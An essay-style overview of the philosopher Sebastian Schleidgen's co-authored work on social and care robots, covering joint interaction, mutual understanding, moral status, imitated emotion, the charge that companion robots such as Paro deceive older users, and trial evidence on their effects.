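# Sebastian Schleidgen on the ethics of care robots in nursing and elderly care

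## Schleidgen's work on robots in care

Sebastian Schleidgen is a German philosopher who works on medical ethics and human–machine interaction. With colleagues at the FernUniversität in Hagen, a distance-learning university, he has written several papers on social robots, which communicate with people through speech, gesture, facial expression or touch. Care homes have begun to try out such robots, and ethicists disagree about whether they belong there. The dispute is partly about deception, since a robot pet may seem to feel affection it does not have. It is also about loneliness, the dignity and autonomy of people who depend on help, and the prospect that machines will replace human carers. Schleidgen's papers are relevant to these issues, although he and his co-authors seldom discuss nursing itself.

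### Care robots and their use today

A care robot assists, monitors or keeps company with people who need care, or helps those who care for them. Existing robots each take over one or a few tasks, and none does all of a nurse's work. Lio, a Swiss robot with an arm on a mobile base, does physical work such as gripping objects or giving massages, depending on the tool attached to the arm. Pearl, a research robot that American universities developed around 2000, monitored an older person's daily routine and issued reminders when something was due. Paro, a furry Japanese robot shaped like a baby seal, keeps people company by moving and making sounds when someone strokes it or speaks to it.

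Discussions of robots in nursing often include simpler devices. *Could robots rescue us from the shortage of skilled workers?*, from Goethe University Frankfurt, introduces the theologian Christof Mandry's work with an imagined scene in which a robotic arm helps a 90-year-old man onto a commode chair. A second device takes his blood pressure and reminds him about his medication, and sensors in the rug by his bed would alert the emergency services if he fell. Only the arm is plainly a robot, while the rest is monitoring equipment, which raises questions about surveillance more than companionship.

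Some care robots, such as Paro, are also social robots, but a lifting arm that never addresses the patient is not. A washing robot, an example from *Social Robots*, could become one if it can also communicate and so respond to a person's social needs during personal hygiene. Social robots can also become care robots. Pepper and Nao, two small robots with heads and arms, came from other fields of service before care homes adopted them, and Sony sold its robot pet AIBO as a consumer product. Schleidgen's arguments are about social robots, so they apply to Paro and would apply to a washing robot that talks, but they have little bearing on a silent lifting arm or a rug with sensors.

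The main public reason for developing care robots is a shortage of staff. In *Robotics for good care* (2020), the Deutscher Ethikrat, Germany's national ethics council, described a hope, by then several years old, that technology would narrow the gap between the demand for nursing and the number of nurses. It suggested that service robots might ease the workload in nursing homes and on wards by letting people live independently at home for longer. According to 2018 figures cited by the council, about three quarters of people receiving care in Germany lived at home and one quarter in residential facilities. A robot that can work only in an institution would therefore not reach most people who receive care.

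Actual use lags well behind these hopes. Robots are not standard equipment in nursing anywhere; there are dozens of prototypes and a smaller number of products on trial. In publications from 2026, governments and funders are still trying to spread the technology. *Nurses’ awareness of ethical issues relating to medical and caregiving robots* (2026) reports that Japan has been promoting medical and long-term care robots to reduce the workload of health professionals, while home-visit nurses look after growing numbers of older people and patients with dementia. *Social problems, technological solutions?* (2026) reports that funding programmes in Germany promote care robotics as a response to a steadily worsening shortage of nursing staff. Such promotion is weak evidence of uptake. Fabisch (2026), in *Robotik in der Pflege?* ("Robotics in care?"), documented a workshop in the Saxon town of Zittau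 on 1 July 2026, where 18 experts from nursing, care-home management, research and engineering were still discussing the basic opportunities, inhibitions and limits they saw in practice.

### From medical ethics to human–machine interaction

Schleidgen worked in bioethics for years before he turned to robots. He took a master's degree in philosophy and sociology at the University of Constance in 2007, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. He then joined a doctoral programme in bioethics at Tübingen, which he interrupted for a fellowship in philosophy at Harvard in 2009 and 2010. In 2011 he moved to the medical ethics institute at LMU Munich to work on the ethics of individualised health care, in which doctors fit treatment to a patient's biological profile. He later published papers on sharing genomic data and on editing the human germline. By 2018 he had a post at the Philosophisch-Theologische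 Hochschule in Vallendar, a college near Koblenz. The college's website had his page under lecturers in nursing science, according to the library record *Schleidgen, Sebastian* in IxTheo.

Schleidgen has also written about how ethicists get from facts and general principles to advice about what to do. The academic directory PhilPeople lists his specialisms as medical ethics and several branches of moral theory, including moral justification and moral uncertainty. In "Mission: Impossible?" (2010), Schleidgen, Michael Jungert and Robert Bauer described three ways in which empirical social science and normative theory might work together. He later wrote two papers about recommendations with a larger group of colleagues. In one, they observed that ethicists who start from the same norm can reach different or even contradictory recommendations for the same situation. In the other, on public health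 research, they asked researchers to state their "bridge principles", the moral premises that connect an empirical finding to a recommendation.

None of these methodological papers is about robots, but the last demand is easy to apply to robots. Suppose a trial finds that nursing-home residents are calmer after an hour with Paro, the robotic seal. This finding alone doesn't show that the home should buy one. That conclusion needs a further premise, for instance that calm is good for these residents whatever they believe about the seal. Someone who thinks the seal deceives them will reject that premise. The example is not Schleidgen's, but it shows why his papers on robots devote so much space to concepts and so little to trial results.

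The robot papers come from a research group at Hagen led by Orsolya Friedrich, a professor with doctorates in medicine and philosophy. The German Research Foundation funds the group through its Emmy Noether programme, which pays for early-career researchers to run their own teams. The group studies "the phenomenon of interaction" in medicine. According to FernUniversität in Hagen's *Human-Machine Interaction*, the researchers want to know what is new in how patients and machines interact, and how this affects individuals and society. Their examples are artificial intelligence, devices that connect to the brain, self-tracking (using apps and sensors to record one's own body or mood) and social robots. They see patients growing more intimate with some technologies or even fusing with them. They also expect the relationship between physician and patient to change, but the description does not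 mention nurses.

Friedrich's department has nonetheless included care robotics in its public programme. Its web page, FernUniversität in Hagen's *Philosophy IV*, lists a lecture evening on AI in care robotics in January 2022 and another on care robotics in April 2023. All the speakers came from other institutions, so the evenings are evidence of the department's interest in the subject, not of Schleidgen's own position. According to FernUniversität in Hagen's *Medical Ethics*, he still works at Hagen in 2026 as a research associate and teaches medical ethics alongside Friedrich.

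### The writings on robots and interaction

Six publications from 2022 and 2023 make up the relevant work. All are joint productions.

- "Imitating the Human" (*NanoEthics*, 2022), by Johanna Seifert, Friedrich and Schleidgen. They ask whether robots that imitate emotion and other human qualities may change what people understand by social interaction.
- "Joint Interaction and Mutual Understanding in Social Robotics" (*Science and Engineering Ethics*, 2022), by Schleidgen and Friedrich. They ask whether a person and a robot can understand each other well enough to act jointly, and answer that for the time being they cannot.
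- "Value change through information exchange in human–machine interaction" (*Prometheus*, 2022), by Friedrich, Selin Gerlek, Seifert and Schleidgen. They ask how dealing with machines may alter what people value.
- "The concept of 'interaction' in debates on human–machine interaction" (*Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*, 2023), by Schleidgen, Friedrich, Gerlek, Galia Assadi and Seifert. They ask what the various disciplines mean by "interaction", and propose the SMPC model, a scheme that describes any interaction by its subjects, modes, purposes and contexts.
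- *Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion* ("Human–machine interaction", 2023), a volume that Friedrich, Seifert and Schleidgen edited. Its question is what new relations between people and technology imply for concepts, for social life and for ethics.
- "Künstliche Intelligenz in Medizin und Pflege" ("Artificial intelligence in medicine and nursing", 2023), a special issue of the journal *Ethik in der Medizin* that Schleidgen and Friedrich edited and introduced. It takes up the ethical questions that AI raises in the two fields.

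Schleidgen is first author of the papers on joint interaction and on the concept of interaction, third of three authors on "Imitating the Human" and last of four on value change. "Schleidgen's view" is therefore shorthand for positions he shares with Friedrich and usually with Seifert. Friedrich and Seifert also wrote a chapter without him, "Interacting with social robots" (2022), whose subtitle places such robots between support, surveillance and "new sociality".

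In *Value change through information exchange in human–machine interaction*, Friedrich, Gerlek and colleagues extend the group's interest from single encounters to their effects over time. People and machines exchange information, and this exchange may shape a person's beliefs, norms and values. Through many such people, it may eventually shape the values of a society. The paper introduces "eValuation" as the general notion for this and develops three specific forms of value change from it, deValuation, reValuation and xValuation, with examples from self-tracking and the use of social robots.

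The idea might also apply to care. A resident who gets an instant and patient reply from a robot at any hour may come to expect the same of the night nurse, and may think less of a nurse who is slow or short-tempered. If many residents and their families came to feel this way, the standard of good care would have changed without anyone deciding to change it. Friedrich and colleagues did not build their argument around nursing, and this extension of it is a conjecture about what people will do. They hold that significant value changes are already emerging in human–machine interaction, but to establish one in a nursing home, researchers would have to ask residents and staff what they value before the robot arrives and again after they have lived with it for some time.

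Judging by the titles listed on his PhilPeople page, Schleidgen has not published on robots or nursing since 2023. In 2024 he published an editorial with Friedrich on the ethics of using AI in medicine, and an article with three other colleagues on how German hospital financing affects reconstructive surgery for patients with mouth cancer. An English version of the article followed in 2025. In 2026 he and a large group that again included Friedrich published a review of neuroethics, the ethics of brain research and brain technology.

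### How much of this concerns care

Little of Schleidgen's work on robots deals with care. *Joint Interaction and Mutual Understanding in Social Robotics* (Schleidgen and Friedrich, 2022) mentions it only in one row of a table. The table lists ten purposes that social robots serve, from verbal communication to education, and names Paro and Pearl under "Elderly Care". Neither robot comes up again, and the paper's argument is about social robots in general and doesn't depend on that row. "Imitating the Human", by Seifert, Friedrich and Schleidgen, names elderly care at the outset as a setting in which robots are meant to form intimate relationships with people, but only as an example. The only title on the list that mentions nursing is that of the special issue, which Schleidgen edited, and the contributors' views are their own.

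Schleidgen and his co-authors give an account of what a social robot can and cannot be to the person it interacts with. Some consequences for care follow fairly directly. For example, if a robot cannot understand a person, a care home should not tell residents that it does. Deciding whether the home should have the robot at all would also require knowing what the robot does for the residents, what they want, and who would sit with them if the robot were not there. Schleidgen has published no paper that sets out a full position on dignity in care, loneliness or staffing, and none that recommends for or against a particular robot.

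## The argument that people and robots do not interact jointly

Schleidgen and Friedrich deny that people and robots can, for the time being, act jointly, but not that they interact. The SMPC model helps distinguish the two claims. Schleidgen, Friedrich and colleagues (2023) found in *The concept of “interaction” in debates on human–machine interaction* that computer scientists, sociologists, psychologists and others all use the word "interaction" differently. The model therefore describes any case by who interacts, how, for what purpose and in what context.

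### One encounter with Paro

The model easily fits an example that is not from the paper, in which a woman with dementia strokes Paro, the robotic seal, in the lounge of a nursing home. The subjects are the woman and the robot, and they are unequal because she has feelings and wishes while it has sensors and a program. The mode is touch, sound and movement, as she strokes the fur and talks, and the seal moves or makes a noise. As for purposes, she may want company or think she is looking after an animal, while the staff may want her to be calm. Paro has a function that its makers gave it but no purpose of its own. The context is a lounge where a member of staff has put the seal on the lap of someone who may not know what it is. Schleidgen and colleagues also consider context important, and remark that the same robot may affect a nursing-home resident and a supermarket customer differently.

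Whether the scene counts as interaction depends on the theory used. The philosopher Luciano Floridi requires only that an agent and its environment can act on each other, which is probably true of Paro. Some sociologists require both sides to recognise each other's goals and intentions, which Paro does not do. Schleidgen and colleagues do not choose a single correct definition, but they advise caution in applying concepts from human relationships to machines, because machines often lack what those concepts presuppose. Schleidgen and Friedrich do take a position on the narrower notion of "joint interaction", arguing that people and robots do not engage in it.

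### From joint action to mutual understanding

Schleidgen and Friedrich start from a common definition in psychology, in which joint action means two or more individuals coordinating their actions in space and time to change something in their surroundings. For example, when two nurses turn a patient in bed, each has to predict what the other will do and adjust to it. Schleidgen and Friedrich take it as widely accepted that people can do this only if they understand each other well enough for the task, which may include understanding each other's intentions, feelings and reasons. They prefer the term "joint interaction" because this understanding depends on the partners interacting. If a robot is to replace one of the nurses, the robot and the remaining nurse must understand each other.

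Roboticists try to make robots understandable by giving them faces, voices and gestures. People readily ascribe knowledge, character and attitudes to such machines, and become more willing to cooperate with them. Schleidgen and Friedrich accept this and don't insist that the tendency is a mental error, but they object that the traits come from the person. Someone who believes that Paro is pleased to see her has projected a feeling onto it and has learned nothing about what goes on inside it. Human-like design therefore creates only a "one-way relation". The philosopher Raul Hakli has suggested that if people conceive of their dealings with robots as social, this is initial evidence that those dealings are social. Schleidgen and Friedrich reply that the claim matters so much morally that it needs a conceptual analysis first.

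Engineers mostly have robots predict human intentions and actions statistically. Schleidgen and Friedrich grant that this seems to work well in many contexts. They use theories of communication and social cognition to examine whether such prediction amounts to understanding.

The mathematician Claude Shannon treated communication as the transfer of a message, which succeeds when the receiver reproduces what the sender selected. He deliberately left out meaning because it depends on who interprets the message and is therefore hard to treat mathematically. A robot can easily meet this standard. If a resident says "I'm fine" in a flat voice and the robot records the words correctly, the transfer has succeeded, even if the robot misses that she is miserable. Schleidgen and Friedrich conclude that the model is too simple to describe how people understand each other.

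Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher, held that other people always differ from us in ways we cannot fully understand, and that this difference is why we need to communicate. On this view, making robots resemble us would not help, because we would only see ourselves in them. But if nobody fully understands anybody else, the theory provides no measure of how much a robot would have to understand. Some writers conclude that robots require a completely different approach. Schleidgen and Friedrich reply that it is still unclear what that approach would be.

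They then consider three accounts of how people grasp each other's mental states.

- Theory-theory holds that people apply a tacit psychological theory, a set of everyday rules that link what someone perceives, wants and feels to what she does. A carer who sees a resident glance at the door every few minutes works out that she is expecting a visitor.
- Simulation theory holds that people put themselves in the other's place, notice what they would think or feel there, and ascribe it to the other. This takes few psychological rules, but it does take a mind with which to run the simulation.
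- The interactionism of the philosopher Shaun Gallagher denies that minds are hidden in the first place. We can see an emotion in someone's posture and hear a belief in what she says, because we meet her as embodied participants in a shared situation.

Schleidgen and Friedrich argue that each account sets requirements that robots cannot meet. On the first two, a robot would have to deal with a wide range of complex mental states, including desires and fears, using either a psychological theory or simulation. On Gallagher's, it would have to be embodied as humans are and, like them, make sense of the world by acting in it. Schleidgen and Friedrich call it an open question whether engineers can achieve that.

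### The case against weaker standards

An obvious reply is to require less of the robot. Johanna Seibt, a philosopher who works on social robotics, proposes speaking of asymmetric sociality where one partner lacks the capacities of a full agent and merely simulates them, more or less completely. Zebrowski and McGraw (2022), in *Carving Up Participation*, explain the idea with Seibt and colleagues' example of people who undress in front of a dog without feeling ashamed. They respond to the social capacities the dog really has and do not imagine that it has human ones. Seibt and colleagues call this "sociomorphing" and believe that it happens with robots too. If they are right, it is too sweeping to call the relation one-way. Paro does react to touch, and a resident who strokes it to get a reaction has understood this correctly.

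Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly's minimal theory of mind uses only two simple states, "encountering", a basic form of perception, and "registration", a rudimentary form of belief. A robot that kept track of where a nurse last saw a walking frame could predict where she would look for it, even if someone had since moved it. In *From tools to social agents* (2020), Anna Strasser used such minimal approaches to work out what an artificial agent would need to take part in a joint action.

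Schleidgen and Friedrich reject both proposals on moral grounds. Calling a robot a partner in joint interaction means treating it as a social agent, which has responsibilities and perhaps rights. They argue that reducing the requirements to what robots can do would either lower our moral standards or create double standards for what counts as joint interaction. They spend only a few sentences on this point, but without it, the answer to their question might well have been that people and robots do interact jointly, to a degree.

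A description can be accurate even if its consequences are unwelcome. Schleidgen and Friedrich's paper seems to have drawn no published reply, but this objection is a serious problem for it. Whether a robot can keep track of what a nurse has seen is a question of fact, and our moral standards have no bearing on it. Schleidgen and Friedrich could answer that "joint interaction", like "colleague", also implies what people may expect of each other, so it is sensible to consider the consequences before using the term more broadly. That seems right, but then the harm has to be likely, and they offer no evidence that it is. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years without expecting less of one another. Double standards are also unfair only where the cases are alike in relevant ways, and Schleidgen and Friedrich themselves think that people and robots are not.

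A separate word for what robots do would avoid the difficulty. In *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, Miller (2025) defines joint action as action in which several agents pursue a collective end, which each agent has and which depends on the others having it too. Two men who lift a piano onto a truck share such an end. Two robots can also lift the piano and adjust to each other as they do so, but they only serve a function that someone programmed into them. Miller calls this a "joint doing". When a robot helps a nurse lift a patient onto a bed, her action and the robot's doing bring about the same result, which is the end she pursues and the function the robot was programmed to serve.

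Miller thus agrees with Schleidgen and Friedrich that robots fall short of joint action, but still has a term for what robots contribute. Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Quasi-Sociality*, also look for concepts to describe cases between tool use and proper social interaction, and discuss whether future language models might be junior participants in asymmetric joint actions. Schleidgen and Friedrich could adopt Miller's term without giving up their view, since they accept that humans and robots "may cause events in the world together".

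### Whether coordination requires understanding

Other researchers doubt that partners need to understand each other's minds. Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, argues that roboticists have wrongly treated social life as a matter of inferring hidden mental states from behaviour. For example, a hand raised in a corridor becomes a greeting partly because the other person responds to it as one. Jung wants robots to learn how to enter an interaction, keep it going and repair it when it breaks down, which they could do without a model of anyone's mind. Brinck and Balkenius (2018), in *Mutual Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, similarly suggest that attention through gaze, voice and touch is enough if the robot is collaborative and both sides tend to imitate each other.

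This is awkward for Schleidgen and Friedrich because, on their account, the role of understanding is to make a partner's actions predictable enough for coordination. They concede that statistical prediction sometimes seems to do this, and if it does, it is unclear why the robot should need anything more.

The most plausible answer is that such predictions may fail when something unusual happens. A lifting robot that has learned how patients normally move may still mishandle one who stiffens with fear, where a nurse who recognised the fear would stop and talk to her. Jung's own examples lend this some support, since the systems that come closest to participating in an interaction so far do so only in specific tasks, such as a lane change by a self-driving car or the handover of an object. Jung's view also has much in common with Gallagher's, so it offers a different account of where understanding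 comes from more than it rejects understanding.

Schleidgen and Friedrich require only as much understanding as is sufficient in a given context, so how much a robot needs will vary with the task. For a routine lift, a good estimate of weight and movement may be enough, while comforting a frightened patient probably takes more. They overlook this difference when they conclude in general that people and robots do not interact jointly.

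### Robots that use language models

The paper appeared in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and discusses robots that talk with older dialogue software. Since then, engineers have begun to use large language models to suggest a robot's next action.

This affects the three accounts of mind reading to different degrees. Theory-theory allows the tacit psychological theory to be learned, and a language model has learned from an enormous amount of writing about what people do when they are frightened, jealous or tired. It is therefore hard to maintain that a robot with such a model has nothing like a psychological theory. Simulation theory requires more, since the robot would need states of its own that resemble the person's, and talking fluently about grief does not prove that it has them. On Gallagher's account the body matters as well, and a language model could give Paro,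 the robotic seal, a voice without changing its body.

In the classic false-belief test, a child watches one character put an object somewhere and leave the room, after which a second character moves it. The child is then asked where the first character will look for it. Jung objects that the test makes the child an onlooker. A language model that reads such a story is an onlooker too, so even a perfect score would not show how a robot copes with a resident who is talking to it. Jung also thinks that language models produce sensible replies by predicting a plausible next step, without inferring mental states. If so, a machine can hold a conversation without the kind of understanding that Schleidgen and Friedrich require.

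In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) studied a related ability by asking ten language models from three companies to assign responsibility to the partners in a collaborative task. They compared the answers with seven existing models of how people do this. People considered how much effort each partner had made and could have made, while the language models relied mainly on force. The difference showed when the collaboration failed. The study did not test mind reading directly, but effort is closely related to what a person is trying to do. A frail man who uses all his strength to get out of a chair exerts very little force, and a robot that judged as these models did might treat him as unwilling. Newer models may judge differently, and the result would need to be tested in care before it could be assumed to apply there.

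Joint interaction would also require mutual understanding. According to *SIL* (2025), a paper on robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, adaptation in current systems is mostly one-way. The robot adjusts to a fixed picture of the person, and nothing keeps their beliefs aligned over time. The paper proposes a system to address this, so the limitation may not last.

Schleidgen and Friedrich restricted their conclusion to "at least for the time being", and these developments do not overturn it. But they weaken one of its supports, because the standard set by theory-theory is no longer clearly out of reach for robots. A robot with a language model may understand a resident in theory-theory's sense while she still has little idea of what the robot is doing.

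### Moral expectations and moral status

Schleidgen and Friedrich conclude from this that we are not entitled to have any moral expectations of robots, and that we are not justified in treating them as moral subjects or moral patients. A moral subject is a being that can have duties and responsibilities, and a moral patient is one to whom others have duties for its own sake.

Löhr (2022), in *Robot rights in joint action*, gives a reason to doubt the first conclusion. People who do something together acquire small claims on each other. If two friends go for a walk and one walks ahead, the other is entitled to ask him to slow down. Löhr argues that such entitlements and duties can hold even between people and robots without feelings, because criticism and praise would still serve to keep the cooperation going. The argument requires only a looser kind of cooperation than genuine joint action,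 but the robots must be able to assess criticism and refuse to cooperate. Löhr thought such robots might not exist yet, and Paro can do neither.

Löhr also distinguishes these entitlements from moral and civil rights. Schleidgen and Friedrich could therefore accept them as rules of cooperation and still deny that we may have moral expectations of a robot. If a lifting robot drops a patient, the nurse may well say that it should have held on, but she would be wrong to blame the robot instead of its manufacturer or the hospital.

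The conclusion about moral patients is harder to defend. Newborn babies and hens cannot coordinate plans with anyone, yet most people believe that it is wrong to hurt them, for their own sake. A lack of joint interaction therefore can't show that something is not a moral patient. This objection, too, does not come from the debate about the paper. On a charitable reading, Schleidgen and Friedrich are answering people who would derive a robot's moral status from its role as a social partner. Without that role, treating the robot as a moral patient would need another justification, such as the ability to suffer, which babies and hens have.

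Philosophers disagree about what could justify giving robots moral consideration. *Social Robots and Society* explains that some look to the morally relevant properties a robot may have, imitate or represent, while others look to how people relate to it. Mark Coeckelbergh takes the second approach in *Towards a social-relational approach*, locating moral significance in the relation between subject and object. On this view, a resident's daily affection for the robot seal Paro might give it some claim to consideration, whether or not it understands her. *How We Respond to Robots and Whether It Matters Morally* argues against accounts that make moral status depend on human responses, finding that they face more problems than accounts based on capacities.

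The capacity view is more convincing in Paro's case, since the seal's ability to suffer would not change if the residents lost interest in it. Miller states that robots are not conscious and cannot feel pain or pleasure. If that is true, it is a much more direct reason to deny that Paro is a moral patient than Paro's failure to interact jointly.

### People with severe dementia

The demanding standard may also exclude some people who receive care. A woman with severe dementia may be unable to follow her carer's reasons or predict what he will do next. If joint interaction required a rich psychological theory or the ability to take another person's perspective, she and the carer would not interact jointly when he washes her. Combined with the step from joint interaction to moral status, this would even cast doubt on whether she is a moral patient. Schleidgen and Friedrich don't draw this conclusion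 and would surely reject it, but they don't discuss such cases. This objection has no published source either.

Schleidgen and Friedrich have a good answer. Understanding only has to be sufficient for the task, and for washing it may be enough that the patient lifts her arm when she sees the cloth. Gallagher's theory also helps, because the carer can see that she doesn't want to eat when she turns her head away from a spoon, and she may respond to his voice and touch even if his words mean little to her. But Schleidgen and Friedrich would then have to prefer Gallagher's theory to the other two, and their paper leaves that choice open.

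They would also have to let simple forms of understanding count, as some researchers already do for young children. In *Group Identification, Joint Attention, and Preferences*, Salice (2024) looks for minimal preconditions of joint action and discusses the thesis that pre-school children act together because they identify with a group. If a little understanding is enough for a child or a person with dementia, Schleidgen and Friedrich cannot exclude robots just for understanding little without applying the kind of double standard they warn against. They would have to name something that the woman in the lounge has and Paro lacks. The most likely candidate is her own feelings and wishes, which a carer can get right or wrong.

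## Imitated emotion, deception and loneliness

In "Imitating the Human", Seifert, Friedrich and Schleidgen ask how robots that behave as if they had feelings may change our understanding of social interaction. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, social robots imitate intelligence, emotion and autonomy, but we usually assume that reciprocal interaction, in which each side responds to the other, requires partners who really have these qualities. The authors therefore compare the technical operations behind the imitation with concepts such as emotionality.

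### What a robot does when it shows emotion

According to Schleidgen and Friedrich's paper on joint interaction, a social robot should, depending on its use, recognise signs of emotion in people, have an internal model of emotions, and express emotional states of its own. The model is usually based on a psychological theory. Words carry the main information, and gaze, posture, gestures and touch supplement it. For example, if a resident cries, the software might classify her face and voice as sad and change a stored value in the model, which makes the robot lower its head and speak more softly.

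A nurse who sits down beside the patient may do much the same things as the robot. But he also feels his sadness, and he feels it because it matters to him how she is. It may lead him to stay at her bedside after his shift has ended. The robot's stored value controls its voice and posture, but nothing is at stake for the robot.

The gap is just as wide with autonomy. Engineers call a robot autonomous if it works without anyone steering it, whereas philosophers usually mean that someone governs herself by reasons or values she accepts. A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous only in the engineers' sense. Intelligence is a harder case, because a robot that correctly answers a resident's question about her tablets has given her what she wanted from an intelligent partner, whereas one that only displays sympathy has not sympathised with her. These examples, which are not from "Imitating the Human",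 show why a comparison has to take each quality separately.

Randall, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Finding ikigai*, give an example of imitated emotion. They showed older Americans a small humanoid robot called QT, some on video and some in person. In the video, QT said, "I'm feeling low today. Exercise always cheers me up," and proposed exercising together. QT does not feel low, and exercise does not cheer it up. In the live demonstrations, a researcher chose its lines from a prepared set, so QT was not autonomous even in the engineers' sense.

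### What imitation may do to the idea of social life

In *Social robots and the risks to reciprocity*, van Wynsberghe (2022) observes that a growing number of roboticists treat reciprocity as a key to successful interaction, and points out how central it is to our moral lives. When a family says that their mother "has company" in the afternoons, they normally imply that someone is with her who could have been elsewhere. The phrase would lose that implication if they began using it when only a robot was with her. After some years, people might expect less of human visits too.

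But they might also keep the two things apart. In a discussion published as Bielefeld University's *How social should AI be* (2024), one speaker distinguished working together, where people recognise each other as social agents, from working next to a machine, where a person only adapts to changes in her surroundings. The speaker considered it open which form of work robots will bring about. If residents come to regard a robot as something they sit next to, their idea of human company may be unharmed.

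Seifert, Friedrich and Schleidgen say only that imitation "may" have an effect. This caution is appropriate, because conceptual analysis can show that a robot's sadness differs from a nurse's but not that people will forget the difference. Their concern is also distinct from deception, because people's shared idea of company could change even if every user knew what the robot was.

### The charge of deception

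Robert and Linda Sparrow made one of the best-known cases against companion robots in *In the hands of machines?* (2006). They argue that older people have social and emotional needs that robots cannot meet, and that it is unethical to try to replace real social contact with an imitation. Robert Sparrow had already argued against robot pets in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002). He claims that an owner can benefit significantly from such a pet only by systematically deluding herself about her relationship with it. He also holds that we have a weak duty to ourselves to see the world accurately, so it is wrong to build a product that relies on the delusion.

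The American sociologist Sherry Turkle bases a similar criticism on field studies of children and older people. Damiano and Dumouchel (2018) explain in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution* that her criticism has two parts. First, the design of social robots presents them as having inner states, so interacting with them seems to involve understanding those states. Second, the robots encourage emotional bonds, which users tend to describe as mutual love and care.

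A false belief of this kind can also leave the user worse off. *Reasons to Respond to AI Emotional Expressions* (2025) points out that human expressions of emotion do more than inform others of a feeling. Crying, for instance, is also an appeal for help. Suppose a robot pet whimpers whenever its owner puts it down. She may stay in her chair and miss supper with the other residents because she wrongly thinks it needs her.

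A robot doesn't intend to mislead anyone, so any deceiver must be a person, such as the designer who chose the robot's whimper or a carer who tells a resident that the robot seal has missed her. The carer is lying, but the designer's choice is closer to putting a smile on a doll. The Deutscher Ethikrat mentions the fear of being "deceived or infantilised", which suggests that being treated like a child may trouble people as much as the false belief does.

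### Whether users are fooled

Many users seem to know that the robot is a machine. Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer argue in *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (2023) that people understand a social robot much as they understand a puppet. They talk to the character while knowing that there is a machine in front of them. A resident who tells Paro about her day may be doing the same, in which case nobody has deceived her.

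This reply is convincing for some beliefs and some residents. A resident may believe that Paro is a live animal, or that it is fond of her. Most residents without dementia would immediately reject the first belief, but some may still hold the second, which is the one that worries Turkle. Asking residents whether they know that the seal is a machine would therefore not settle the matter. A woman with dementia may believe at ten o'clock that Paro is an animal and no longer believe it at eleven. The comparison with puppets helps little in her case, because she may not be able to remind herself at any time, as a member of the audience can, that it is only a show.

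Damiano and Dumouchel reject a premise of the charge, that ascribing feelings to a robot has to be an error. They call anthropomorphism "a fundamental tool" for successful relations between people and robots, and think of emotion less as a private inner state than as something that arises between partners who adjust to each other. They conclude that we should ask whether a particular robot and a particular person have a meaningful exchange, instead of whether machines can have emotions, which invites a general "no". The answer may differ from one robot to the next.

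Fischer's *Why Collaborative Robots Must Be Social (and even Emotional) Actors* supports them by pointing out that emotional displays help people to coordinate, and that many are conventions with little feeling behind them. A nurse who says "lovely to see you" at the end of a double shift may feel only tired, and nobody accuses him of deceiving the patient. Fischer argues that robots will have to produce such signals too if they are to work with people for long.

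That seems right for greetings and other small courtesies, which mislead nobody because everyone knows the convention and the patient can discount the nurse's words. But a resident who believes that a robot loves her has not recognised a convention, and she may arrange her days around the belief. Successful emotional coordination can also involve deception, since a marriage swindler coordinates his feelings with his victim's extremely well. Damiano and Dumouchel are right that we need to look at particular cases, but that includes looking at what the person believes she is getting.

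Schleidgen and Friedrich stand somewhere between Turkle and her critics. They read Turkle as treating anthropomorphism as a mistake in itself. They disagree, but regard it as misleading when designers exploit it. It may then create an illusion of understanding and lead people to expect a robot to understand them in return or observe human social norms. Their objection concerns what designers do with people's projection as well as the fact that it is one-way. They conclude that it is morally important not to raise expectations too high. QT's remark about feeling low would be an obvious thing to change. They do not say that Paro wrongs the people who stroke it, and their argument does not commit them to saying so.

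### Care from something that does not care

Even a robot that deceives nobody may be out of place in good care. In *Robots and the Possibility of Humanistic Care* (2022), Simon Coghlan considers whether a robot without feelings can take part in humanistic care, which means responding to the patient as a person with her own feelings and history, not only keeping her clean and fed.

If humanistic care requires the carer to be moved by the patient's distress, a robot without feelings cannot provide it alone. But several people usually share a patient's care, and they use things that feel nothing, such as photographs and music. To give an example that is not Coghlan's, a robot could tell the nurse that today is a resident's wedding anniversary and play the song the resident danced to. The nurse would provide the concern, and the robot would contribute to humanistic care without pretending to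 feel anything. If the robot played her the song with no one else there, that would be a poorer example of such care, even if she enjoyed the music just as much.

### Studies of companion robots

Prescott and Robillard (2020), in *Are friends electric?*, see growing evidence that cooperative and emotionally responsive robots could benefit people of all ages, although the dispute about possible harms continues. Some of the evidence comes from very small studies. *The Tool, the Pet, the Carer & the Warden* (2026) summarises one in which ten people aged 65 to 85 spent time with a robot dog called Golden Pup. It gave them joy and prompted memories, and even those who were afraid of it at first became actively involved. In another, 25 older adults, two people with dementia and 17 care partners gave their views on two robots. They valued robots that responded to their emotions but also mentioned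 stigma, including the risk that such a robot would make an older person look childish. Studies this small can show how people react to a robot, but they provide little evidence of how much it reduces loneliness.

In a randomised trial published in 2013 as *The Psychosocial Effects of a Companion Robot*, Hayley Robinson and colleagues assigned 40 residents of a New Zealand care facility either to sessions with Paro, two hours a week for 12 weeks, or to the facility's normal activities. Loneliness fell significantly in the Paro group compared with the control group. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single facility. The researchers also observed that more residents joined in conversations about Paro than about the facility's dog, so some of the benefit may have come from talking to other residents.

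A much larger Australian trial had a better comparison. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (2017), Wendy Moyle and colleagues studied 415 people with dementia in 28 care facilities. Some facilities used Paro, some used the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and the rest continued usual care. Residents had the seal to themselves for 15 minutes, three times a week, for ten weeks. The working Paro did better than usual care on some measures of mood and agitation, but its only advantage over the switched-off seal was that residents looked at it and talked to it more.

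The trial did not measure loneliness, but its result matters for the dispute about deception. Sparrow assumes that people benefit from a robot pet because they have deluded themselves about it. If an unresponsive soft toy improves mood about as much as the robot, imitated feeling can hardly account for most of the benefit. That weakens Sparrow's argument, although some residents with dementia may have taken the toy for an animal too. The result also weakens the case for buying the robot, since a soft toy is far cheaper.

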